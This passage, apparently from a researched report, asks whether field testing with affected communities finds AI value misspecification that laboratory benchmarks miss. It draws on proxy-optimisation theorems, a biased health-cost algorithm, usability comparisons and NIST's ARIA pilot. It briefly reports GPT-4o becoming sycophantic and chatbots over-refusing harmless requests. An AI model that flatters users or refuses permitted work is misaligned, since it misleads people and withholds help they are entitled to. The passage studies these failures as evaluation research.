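# Can field testing with affected communities find value misspecification that laboratory evaluations miss?

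## What value misspecification is and how AI systems are tested for it

Value misspecification occurs when an AI system's stated goal, its training signal or the score its makers judge it by omits or misweighs something that matters to the people the system affects. Such a system can work exactly as designed and still serve those people badly. Developers mostly use tests whose conditions they set themselves to look for faults. Some researchers and public bodies favour testing the system where people will use it, together with the people it will affect.

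The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a New York organisation that works to involve the public in testing and governing AI, gives a hypothetical example in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. A woman in India tells an AI chatbot, in a mix of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She does not want to send him to jail, and she asks how she can stay safe. The chatbot replies in English that under India's 2005 domestic violence law she can complain to a Protection Officer or apply to a magistrate. This is correct, and CIP thinks the answer would pass most benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule), though it does not report testing this. But the reply does not address her actual problem, which is how to stay safe without putting her husband in prison.

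CIP compares the reply with two better answers. One refers her to a confidential 24-hour women's helpline where someone will speak her language. The other explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her, and that this is different from sending him to jail. The original reply failed because it left out the legal fact she most needed, not because it gave legal information, which the second answer also does.

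### Wrong targets and other faults

AI researchers have often defined misspecification by what the designer meant. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes it as a gap between what the designer intended (the ideal specification) and what the designer implemented (the design specification). That definition is too narrow for cases like the woman's, because a designer who never thought about wives who want protection without prosecution may have implemented exactly what he intended. The standard for value misspecification is what the affected people value, whether or not the designer considered it.

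*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses $\pi$ for the system's way of acting, $G_H(\pi)$ for its expected performance on the stated human objective, and $G_S(\pi)$ for its expected performance on the criterion that someone specified for the system. The worrying case is a change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ with $G_S(\pi') > G_S(\pi)$ but $G_H(\pi') < G_H(\pi)$, where the score goes up but the outcome gets worse. Someone who watches only $G_S$ will not see the outcome get worse. $G_H$ also covers only the stated objective, so if nobody asked people like the woman in the example what they want, their concern is missing from $G_H$ too, and the two measures can agree while both are wrong.

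*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses simulated traffic to illustrate several ways a target can go wrong. The real aim is short commutes without much acceleration, but the system learns from a proxy, a measurable stand-in. The designer can give part of the aim the wrong weight, for example by penalising lane changes too lightly. The designer can also substitute a different concept, such as using speed in place of commuting time, or measure over too small an area, such as tracking speed only near the point where roads merge. The paper tested nine flawed proxies in four environments. Five produced misaligned behaviour and four did not, so a flawed target does not always lead to harm. A chatbot scored on whether its legal references are correct would be a case of substituted concepts, because the target is correctness instead of help.

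Other faults can look like value misspecification from the outside. If the chatbot had misread the woman's Hindi or cited a repealed law, that would have been a capability failure, because it would have had the right aim but lacked the skill. A reply cut off by a server crash would have been a software fault. If the husband had asked the chatbot to work out where his wife was staying, that would have been misuse, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines as a user instructing the system to cause harm. The woman's case best fits the paper's category of "mistakes", in which a system causes harm without realising it. The paper says ordinary safety engineering, including testing, should cut such harms drastically, but this depends on testers recognising the harm.

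Real failures often have more than one cause. The chatbot's English reply to a question largely in Hindi may simply reflect weak language ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions against automatically blaming the objective; an investigator has to trace each failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction among them.

### Laboratory and field

A laboratory evaluation is any test under conditions that the evaluator sets. Benchmarks are the most common kind. In medicine, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes collections of multiple-choice exam questions, and a leaderboard showing whether models pass professional medical exams from 28 countries. Laboratory evaluations also include tests with simulated users, staged tasks, and most red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. *Reality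 Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks for generative AI score a single question and answer at a time, and that evaluators often use another language model (an "LLM judge") to do the scoring because of the volume. Such tests measure what Schwartz and colleagues call first-order effects, meaning the immediate output, but not second-order effects, such as whether the woman is any safer a month later.

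A field test is a trial in the setting where the system is or will be in use, by people pursuing their own purposes. Evaluators use the term loosely. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which five organisations submitted seven applications for model testing, red teaming and "field testing". The glossary of NIST (2025) defines field testing as people interacting with applications in realistic settings. But the testers worked from instructions that began with phrases such as "Suppose you want to plan a meal", and a NIST planning document refers to "pseudo-real world conditions". The testers did bring their own diets and travel preferences, and they chose their own topics in a "free play" session, which is closer to ordinary use than a fixed list of prompts.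 The pilot's field testing was still a laboratory evaluation with human testers, because they used the applications to carry out the test and not for purposes of their own.

### Who takes part

An affected community consists of the people who bear a system's consequences, whether or not they use it. When a hospital buys prediction software for its doctors, the patients are affected even though they never use it. Participation means involving such people in design or testing, and the degree of involvement varies widely. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes four modes. Designers may consult people, for example by having them rank options. They may include them in a discussion of options that someone else drew up, or collaborate with them on candidate designs. In the fourth mode, the participants own the process and decide how it runs and what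 its outcome is.

Co-creation means that affected people help make the system, its goal or its test, rather than only comment on it. Hamna and colleagues co-created a test in their project Samiksha, which began with interviews at five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen paid speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam helped write 810 health questions, such as whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue. Then 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, scored the answers of three language models.

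In a living lab, users, researchers and providers do this kind of work for years in everyday surroundings. The European Network of Living Labs (ENoLL) centres its definition on "systematic user co-creation" in real-life settings, and ENoLL's *Living Labs* distinguishes the standing organisation from the projects it runs. Botnia Living Lab, for example, has its own method for involving users that it can reuse across projects.

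### Two factors, four kinds of test

Tests that take place in a real setting often also involve affected people, but a test can do either without the other.

| | Testers without a personal stake | Testers with a personal stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory setting** | Benchmark: a model answers medical exam questions and a fixed key scores it | Community scoring: speakers of local languages judge a model's answers to health questions |
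| **Field setting** | Usage data: a developer's staff study the logs of a live product | Participatory field test: nurses try out a new system on their own wards |

In the usage-data cell, the users of a live product have a stake in it, but someone else examines the records of their use and decides which count as failures. For example, two of the health organisations in Samiksha shared real queries from their own chatbots, with the users' consent. An analyst who searches such queries for problems is doing the kind of testing this cell describes.

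People also differ in how much they have at stake. Someone who scores an answer about tuberculosis usually has less at stake than someone whose brother has the disease. The Samiksha question writers came from the language communities concerned and used chatbots regularly, but they were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had been to university, and they were paid per item.

The nurses come from the Florence project, which ran from 1984 to 1987. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, report that the project involved at least two hospital wards, so that the design would not be tied to one ward's habits, and produced two prototypes and a pilot system. The hospital kept using the pilot system after the project formally ended.

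The table is most useful for interpreting evidence. Suppose a benchmark finds five problems with a health chatbot and a six-week trial with patients finds twenty (the numbers are invented). If staff reading the logs from those weeks would have found eighteen, most of the gain came from the setting, and the patients' own judgement added little. If patients scoring answers in an office would have found eighteen, most of the gain came from their stake, and the developer could have skipped the field trial. It is also possible that either change alone would have found only six or seven, and that the rest come to light only when people with a stake use the system for their real needs. The total gain is the effect of the setting, plus the effect of the stake, plus the effect of combining them. A study that compares only the top-left cell with the bottom-right one cannot separate these three effects,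 however carefully it is run, without results from the other two cells.

### From trade unions to AI

Participatory design began with Scandinavian trade unions. In 1971 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started a project with Kristen Nygaard and other computer scientists that led to agreements on new technology at work. The Swedish DEMOS project followed from 1975 to 1979. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) describes a locomotive repair shop whose workers disliked management's new computer planning system. The dispute began over how much time each task should get. After working through it with the researchers, the union members decided that the main problem was the system's assumptions that work could be deskilled and that only management should plan. Today this would be called value misspecification. The UTOPIA project (1981 to 1984) designed page make-up tools with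 newspaper graphics workers, but it did so in a laboratory, with paper boxes in place of the mouse and the laser printer. Worker participation also did not settle whose values counted, since Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticise UTOPIA for favouring one craft over others in the same trade, such as the women who typed in the journalists' copy.

The term "living lab" goes back to William Mitchell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used it for a laboratory home where volunteers stayed temporarily while researchers recorded their routines. According to Schuurman, De Los Ríos White and Desole (2025), in *Living Lab origins, developments, and future perspectives*, Europeans adopted the name in the early 2000s and moved the work into people's real surroundings. The European Network of Living Labs (ENoLL) started on 20 November 2006 with 19 labs and now has over 170 members. According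 to Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, early AI research largely missed the earlier waves of participation, and when the field did turn to non-experts, it was often for labour, as when over 49,000 crowd workers filtered pictures for the ImageNet dataset. Calls to give people a real say grew after documented harms in criminal justice, healthcare and hiring, and so did the suspicion that some participation is for show. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, now want to apply the Scandinavian principles to AI.

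### How much say participants have had

Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the authors. Every project let people shape the user interface. Eight involved them in the system's scope and purpose, and eight took their input on the model itself, for example on its features, its objective function or its decision threshold. No project let participants decide against using AI, partly because a project that had dropped AI would be unlikely to appear in the sample. Project leaders picked most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Only 18 projects met the same people more than once, and one interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

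Value misspecification is a fault in a system's purpose and objective, where participants had the least influence. People whom designers invite to improve a screen may well notice that the system optimizes for the wrong thing, but nobody has asked them about its objective.

Later reviews reach similar conclusions but add little independent evidence. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 projects, some drawn from Delgado and colleagues' collection. Researchers usually initiated recruitment, mostly of end users and data workers, and many papers omitted details of how they did this. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) finds that experts still tend to define the problem and that others often join for a single phase. Elmqvist and colleagues say that most participation comes after the core decisions about a system's architecture. Both judgements rely on earlier literature,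 not a new count. The 2023 figures also describe only published research, and companies have little reason to publish papers on whether they consult their users.

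## Why a laboratory test can repeat the mistake it should catch

A laboratory test can catch a mistake in a system's target only if the test scores something the target leaves out. Often the same people write both and leave out the same things. A value that is hard to measure is as hard to include in the test as in the target.

### How an incomplete target does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when a system optimises an incomplete target. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so nobody can have plenty of everything, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The designer includes only $J$ of these attributes in the target, with $J < L$. The system then keeps changing the world to increase the target's value.

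Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest level. If an unnamed attribute were still above that level, the system could remove a little of it and spend the freed resources on a named attribute. That would raise the target's value, so the process would not have settled.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the target. The total of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls. Choosing a different pair does not prevent the fall.

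### A worked example

Suppose people value three things, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and there are nine units of resources to divide among them. The true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{c}$, so each extra unit of something adds less than the one before. The target leaves out $c$, so the system maximises $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$. It starts from an equal split and moves one unit at a time out of $c$, sharing it between $a$ and $b$.

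| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Target | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.464 | 5.196 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.742 | 5.156 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.000 | 5.000 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.243 | 4.243 |

A test that scores only $a$ and $b$ measures both correctly and shows a 22% improvement, even though the true value has fallen by 18%. Adding more questions about $a$ and $b$ would make the 22% estimate more precise but would not reveal the fall.

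Early success is weak evidence that a target is complete, because most of the harm comes late. Taking the first unit from $c$ lowers the true value by 0.04, and taking the last lowers it by 0.76, so a short trial might find almost nothing wrong even if it did measure $c$. Pursuing an incomplete target can also raise the true value at first. If the system had started with one unit each of $a$ and $b$ and seven of $c$, moving to the equal split would have raised the true value from 4.646 to 5.196. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result in a more general setting: maximising a flawed proxy can improve matters if the system's capabilities are sufficiently limited, but causes a catastrophe if the system is sufficiently capable.

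### What the result assumes

In the example, the loss stops at 0.953 because $c$ cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. An unnamed attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.) Diminishing returns like those in the example tend to satisfy this second condition.

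The model also assumes that the system optimises to the end, that the target stays fixed, and that every attribute competes for the same resources. If keeping $c$ uses none of those resources, the system gains nothing by reducing it. The model includes only one person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work, so their result does not cover disagreements within an affected community.

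They consider two remedies. The system could leave the unnamed attributes as they are, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. Or the person could keep updating the target to name whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. But the person also has to notice that $c$ is running out, which a test that scores only $a$ and $b$ won't show.

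Including every attribute in a target does not solve the problem if the weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) responded to the philosopher Neth's objection that the original model covers only targets with something missing. They studied targets that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently from how people do. For any outcome in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing, some target of this kind leads to it, even if it is the one people like least. Their example is a restaurant system that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The theorem does not show that such targets are likely.

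Similarly, if the target in the worked example includes $c$ at a tenth of its proper weight, the system keeps about 0.045 units of it and the true value ends at 4.444, barely better than if $c$ were left out. A benchmark that adds a few questions about a neglected value to thousands of other questions could underweight that value in the same way.

### Three gaps in a laboratory test

**No criterion for the missing value.** This is the gap in the worked example. A better laboratory test can close it once somebody has named the value and found a way to score it. For example, refusal benchmarks reward a chatbot for declining dangerous requests, and a chatbot can do well on them by declining harmless requests too. Once somebody saw this excessive caution as a fault, researchers built separate benchmarks for over-refusal, and the laboratory could measure the trade-off well. *What AI Benchmarks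 Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal.

A test in the real world still needs the right criterion for success. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI later explained that its offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had its A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on live users. The small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company also believes that training on users' feedback probably made the problem worse, since feedback can favour agreeable answers. A test that counts approval will tend to count flattery as a success, even with real users and real conversations.

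If none of a test's situations come from the people concerned, the test may have the right criterion but never present the situation in which it matters. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible settings. The system's values match people's values for three settings, but it ranks the fourth, which makes two trains crash, above the others. A test that covers only the first three settings finds no fault, and each additional switch doubles the number of settings to check. They also prove that, in a world that varies continuously, a disastrous target can pass any test of agreement on sampled situations, however little disagreement the test allows. They concede that the target in their proof is rather unnatural.

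A laboratory can close much of this gap by collecting real questions from the people concerned, as the Samiksha project did with health questions in India. But few benchmarks come close to real use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 12.3% took all their items from easily available datasets. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers about 210 safety benchmarks, 68% of which test only single exchanges. Such a benchmark could include the question from the woman whose husband hits her, but not what she asks after reading the reply.

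In a laboratory test, nobody has to live with the consequences of an answer. Evaluators can simulate those consequences with longer conversations or simulated users, but a simulation includes only the effects its makers thought of. If they left out $c$, the simulation cannot show $c$ running out. Better laboratory work can cover more effects, but not the ones nobody predicted. To find those, evaluators need information about what happened to real people, which may come from a field test or from existing records.

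### A wrong target found in records alone

Researchers needed only existing records to find the best-known case of value misspecification in health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital, and no patients took part in the analysis.

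The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm would therefore have passed a test that compared its predictions with actual costs. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Predicting costs therefore led the algorithm to underrate Black patients' needs, even though it did not use race as an input. When the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

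Doctors had the final say on many patients, but they corrected little of this. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, while random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. So professionals using the system on real patients had not made up for the fault.

Changing the target made a much bigger difference. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on nearly 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

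The researchers could do this because they already had a second measure of need: the same patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. They could therefore compare the algorithm's predictions with the needs the programme was meant to address. They also knew what to check from the programme's stated goal, which was to help people with complex needs, and from earlier research, which had long shown that US health care spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. In the worked example's terms, $c$ was already a column in their data. Someone with the same records could have run the comparison before any hospital used the software.

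This is strong evidence that value misspecification can be found without participation or a field trial. The same method would work on a proxy for poverty, such as Indonesia's, if the analyst had another measure of poverty to compare it with. It works less well when nobody has recorded the missing value. A chatbot's logs, for instance, are unlikely to show whether the woman in CIP's example stayed safe. A second measure can also share the weaknesses of the first. People who rarely see a doctor have low medical costs and few diagnoses, so both measures can understate how sick they are.

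### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Checking construct validity, an idea AI researchers borrowed from psychology, means comparing a score with what it is supposed to measure. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the hospital algorithm would have passed a conventional check of this kind, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. But the result depends on what the checker thinks the score is for. Although cost is a valid measure of use, it measures need poorly, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by checking it against need.

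Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a language model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a mathematics benchmark. Many benchmarks offer little support for inferring ability from a score. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports that only 38% of safety benchmarks base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, and that the "truth" they score against typically comes from automatic labelling or an LLM judge. When an LLM judge is used, its score is a proxy for a definition that may itself be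 a proxy for what people want.

Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in the same order. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning mostly did. Benchmarks of bias, refusal and safety detection often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. A concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently, so the researchers do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) raises a similar doubt about HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, which can measure "harmful refusal" only if the term refers to a single thing.

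In one question from BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so a model that has only become better at reasoning may appear to have become less biased. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise and fall with general capability.

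Checks like these can expose a bad measure of a named value, but they are much less likely to find a value that nobody has named, because benchmarks that all leave out $c$ can still agree perfectly. Desai and colleagues also excluded benchmarks that need human scoring, so their results provide little evidence about tests like Samiksha.

Content validity is the check that comes closest to catching this mistake. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of a concept or only the part that is easy to measure. Judging this requires knowing the full scope. *Position* (2025), which treats AI evaluation as a problem of social science measurement, says that anyone can question content validity but that people with specific expertise in the concept are often best placed to do so. For advice on domestic violence, those experts would surely include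 women who have lived with it. Evaluators do not often seek such expertise. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% covered technical performance and 30% included any human-centred evaluation.

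## What testing in a real setting adds

The most direct way to learn what a real setting adds is to test the same system in a laboratory and in the field, then compare the results. Researchers who study mobile devices did this repeatedly in the 2000s, because field tests took a lot of work and it was unclear whether they were worth it. AI evaluators have far fewer such comparisons.

### A patient record on two wards

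Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues (2004), in *Is it Worth the Hassle?*, tested MobileWard, a prototype patient record on a handheld computer for nurses doing their morning rounds. When a nurse walks into a ward, the screen automatically shows the patients there. Six nurses used it for set tasks in a laboratory fitted out as part of a hospital, with two furnished wards, a hallway and students lying in the beds. Six others used it with real patients at the Hospital of Frederikshavn in Denmark, where they did whatever the morning's work required.

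Two teams of researchers then watched about six hours of video and listed the usability problems, meaning anything in the design that confused or hindered a nurse. They found 37 problems, 36 in the laboratory test and 23 in the hospital test. Fourteen appeared only in the laboratory and one only at the hospital. The field test took 65 person-hours, compared with 34 for the laboratory test, mostly because of planning, travel, and setting up the equipment with real data.

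The laboratory test found more problems partly because researchers had more control over it. None of the nurses at the hospital used MobileWard's note-taking function, so the field test could not find problems with it. Field sessions also averaged only 15 minutes, while laboratory sessions took 20 to 40. Kjeldskov and colleagues add that some of the problems found in the laboratory may have been false alarms that nurses would never encounter at work, but that they cannot tell from their data.

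Some nurses doubted whether the system had correctly saved what they entered, which was the one problem found only in the hospital. Kjeldskov and colleagues attribute this to the real work, in which nurses must avoid errors. In the laboratory, a lost temperature reading would have harmed nobody. The prototype may well have saved everything, in which case a check of the database would have found no fault. But the nurses also wanted to be sure that their entries had been saved, and the design did not give them that assurance.

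Counting a problem as "found" in both settings can hide a large difference in how many people it affects. All six nurses at the hospital, but only one in the laboratory, were confused by how the screen changed from room to room or did not understand why it changed. If the setting made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time, although the researchers chose this problem from 37 after seeing the results. They suspect that the nurses disliked losing control over their tools in work where mistakes are dangerous. A team that ran only the laboratory test would have seen one confused nurse and might have decided that she needed more training.

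Both groups were nurses, so the study mainly compares settings. It doesn't isolate the setting completely, because the nurses also had more at stake on a real ward. The patients, who would suffer from a wrong reading, had little part in either test. Students played the patients in the laboratory. In the hospital, the researchers could not film real patients for ethical reasons, so the only video came from a small camera clipped to the device.

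### A comparison that came out the other way

Two years later, Nielsen, Overgaard and colleagues (2006) reached the opposite conclusion in *It's Worth the Hassle!* Of the 76 usability problems they found in another mobile system, 32 appeared in both settings, 28 only in the field and 16 only in the laboratory. Problems with mental workload came up only in the field.

The two studies used "laboratory" and "field" for very different things. Kjeldskov and Skov (2014), in *Was it Worth the Hassle?*, point out that the laboratory participants in the 2006 study sat at a table, while the "field" was a warehouse at a technical school that resembled a real workplace. The participants were apprentices, not experienced workers. The warehouse had more in common with the mock ward of 2004 than with the real hospital.

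Seen this way, the results are compatible. In both studies, the test that found more problems had people doing set tasks in surroundings that imitated their workplace. The 2006 study compared this with a test at a table, and the 2004 study compared it with a test during real work. Realistic surroundings and making sure that somebody tries every function both seem to help. With so few participants, this is only a plausible reading, but it explains more than assuming that one team was right about field tests and the other was wrong.

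Kjeldskov and Skov reviewed 153 publications that cited the 2004 study. Sixteen of them compared laboratory and field tests, and none repeated the original experiment. One study with 20 people in each setting found no difference in the number of problems. Another compared people at a table with people on a train and found additional problems on the train. Some researchers ran their field tests in a city centre at rush hour, and others ran theirs just outside their own research building.

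After ten years, they concluded that there was still no definite answer. They thought researchers should ask when and how to go into the field, and recommended long studies of real use in which the researcher gives up control. They also rejected the measure they had used, the number of usability problems found. These counts are easy to compare but leave out much of what a field study can show, and they vary between evaluators, who often disagree about what qualifies as a problem.

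Both studies counted difficulties in operating a device, which limits what they can show about value misspecification more than their small samples do. A nurse might find MobileWard easy to use and still object that it keeps her eyes on a screen when a frightened patient wants to talk. That objection would be on neither list unless it also caused her trouble with the device. So neither the 36 to 23 result favoring laboratories nor the 48 to 60 result favoring field tests is evidence about which setting finds more missing values. The nurses' worry about saved data is more relevant than either result, but it is a single case.

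### Three kinds of test on the same AI applications

The closest counterpart in AI is NIST's ARIA pilot, which tested the same applications with scripted prompts ("model testing"), red teaming and assigned scenarios ("field testing").

The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) deliberately uses scenarios that stand in for riskier ones. A chatbot that must not reveal the plot of a television series stands in for one that must not reveal dangerous biological information. A meal planner stands in for systems that may serve some groups worse than others, and a travel planner called Pathfinder stands in for systems that confidently state falsehoods. The plan describes this as removing the specific risk while keeping the actions that go with it. This makes the tests safe and reusable, but it also removes most of what the testers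 have at stake, since someone with a nut allergy could test the meal planner without having to eat the meal.

There were few scripted prompts. The meal planner received eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with requirements such as feeding eight people, spending under $50, or catering for a vegetarian or someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, for instance by getting the planner to include an ingredient the user had ruled out. Field testers chatted with an application until they felt they had the information they needed, then filled in a questionnaire on whether it was helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying. Trained annotators judged the conversations from all three kinds of test. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot drew on the perceptions of 51 red teamers and 19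 field testers.

NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application will not do what its intended use requires. It then averaged them in stages, mostly using means, but using medians for the field testers' answers. The first two columns of figures below show the example scores NIST published for three applications. The last column is a recalculation that uses only the five annotation questions common to both kinds of test.

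| Application | Model test | Field test | Field test, five shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder (travel) | 0.72 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

The travel planner and the television chatbot looked riskier in the field test than in the model test, and the meal planner looked much safer. But the published scores measure different things, because the field score also includes the testers' opinions and extra annotation questions, such as whether a reply contained superfluous information. On the questions both tests shared, the gap for the television chatbot shrinks from 2.00 points to 0.59, so most of it came from differences in what NIST asked, not necessarily from how the chatbot behaved. The gaps for the other two barely change.

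Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble how people plan meals. The first reason is unlikely to explain the whole result, because annotators answered the shared questions for both tests and still scored the field conversations as far less risky. The prompts are probably a cause. Several begin with phrases such as "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense when the application receives each prompt on its own. If the prompts did cause the result, the human testers helped by exposing a false alarm. Greenberg and colleagues also warn that the high model-test scores come from small samples.

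The television chatbot shows that testers and annotators can notice different things. Testers gave it 0.0, the lowest possible score, for revealing spoilers, while annotators gave it 3.26 for breaking rules. The two questions differ somewhat, because the chatbot also broke a rule if it withheld information it was allowed to give. But a viewer who has not seen the later episodes may also fail to recognise a spoiler. Testers found the chatbot less useful than annotators did. They scored it 5.00, the middle of the scale, for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, whereas annotators gave the quality of its responses a fairly reassuring 1.67. Either an overcautious chatbot or one that knew little about television would produce this pattern.

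These scores support only limited conclusions. NIST warns that comparing the three applications is not meaningful, because each had a different task. Comparing two kinds of test on one application makes more sense, but the scores have no margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues also consider the method better suited to describing a system than to ranking several. The annotators were sometimes unsure whether a rule had been broken. Before calibration, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

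The pilot was also poorly suited to finding a value that nobody had thought of. Under the pilot's plan, testers and annotators were to judge the applications against packets that defined acceptable and unacceptable behaviour in advance. The questionnaires left some room for surprises, because field testers could explain in their own words why they would or would not cook the recommended meal, and red teamers could report harmful results outside the scenario. But NIST's example scores include only five of the field testers' ratings and none of these written answers. The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which NIST published in September 2026, outlines the components of this kind of evaluation, but as a planning guide it does not change what the pilot's scores can support.

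### Real people without the real setting

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, shows how much can change when people use a system, even if the rest of the test is artificial. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public short descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Participants had to decide what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some had the help of one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they liked.

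When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. On both measures they did no better than the control group.

Participants often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always take up its correct suggestions. Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

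Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to replace human testers with language models, since simulated patients tend to give the relevant details in an orderly way. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but finding out would take another test with people.

The study was still a laboratory evaluation, because the participants were not ill and doctors had decided beforehand which answers were right. It shows that testing with human users adds something, but not what a real setting or a personal stake would add beyond that. The study found a bad proxy rather than a new value, since everyone already agreed that a patient with a bleed on the brain should go to hospital. An exam score measures a model's knowledge, but the public needs a model that helps them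 decide. The researchers could expose this gap because they already had a measure of good decisions to compare with the score, much as Obermeyer and colleagues had a second measure of patients' needs.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An older study comes closer to showing a real setting reveal a missing value. Google had developed a deep learning system to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. On existing photographs, it had performed about as well as specialists, catching over 90% of the eyes that needed attention and clearing over 90% of those that did not. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand, before and during the system's use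 there.

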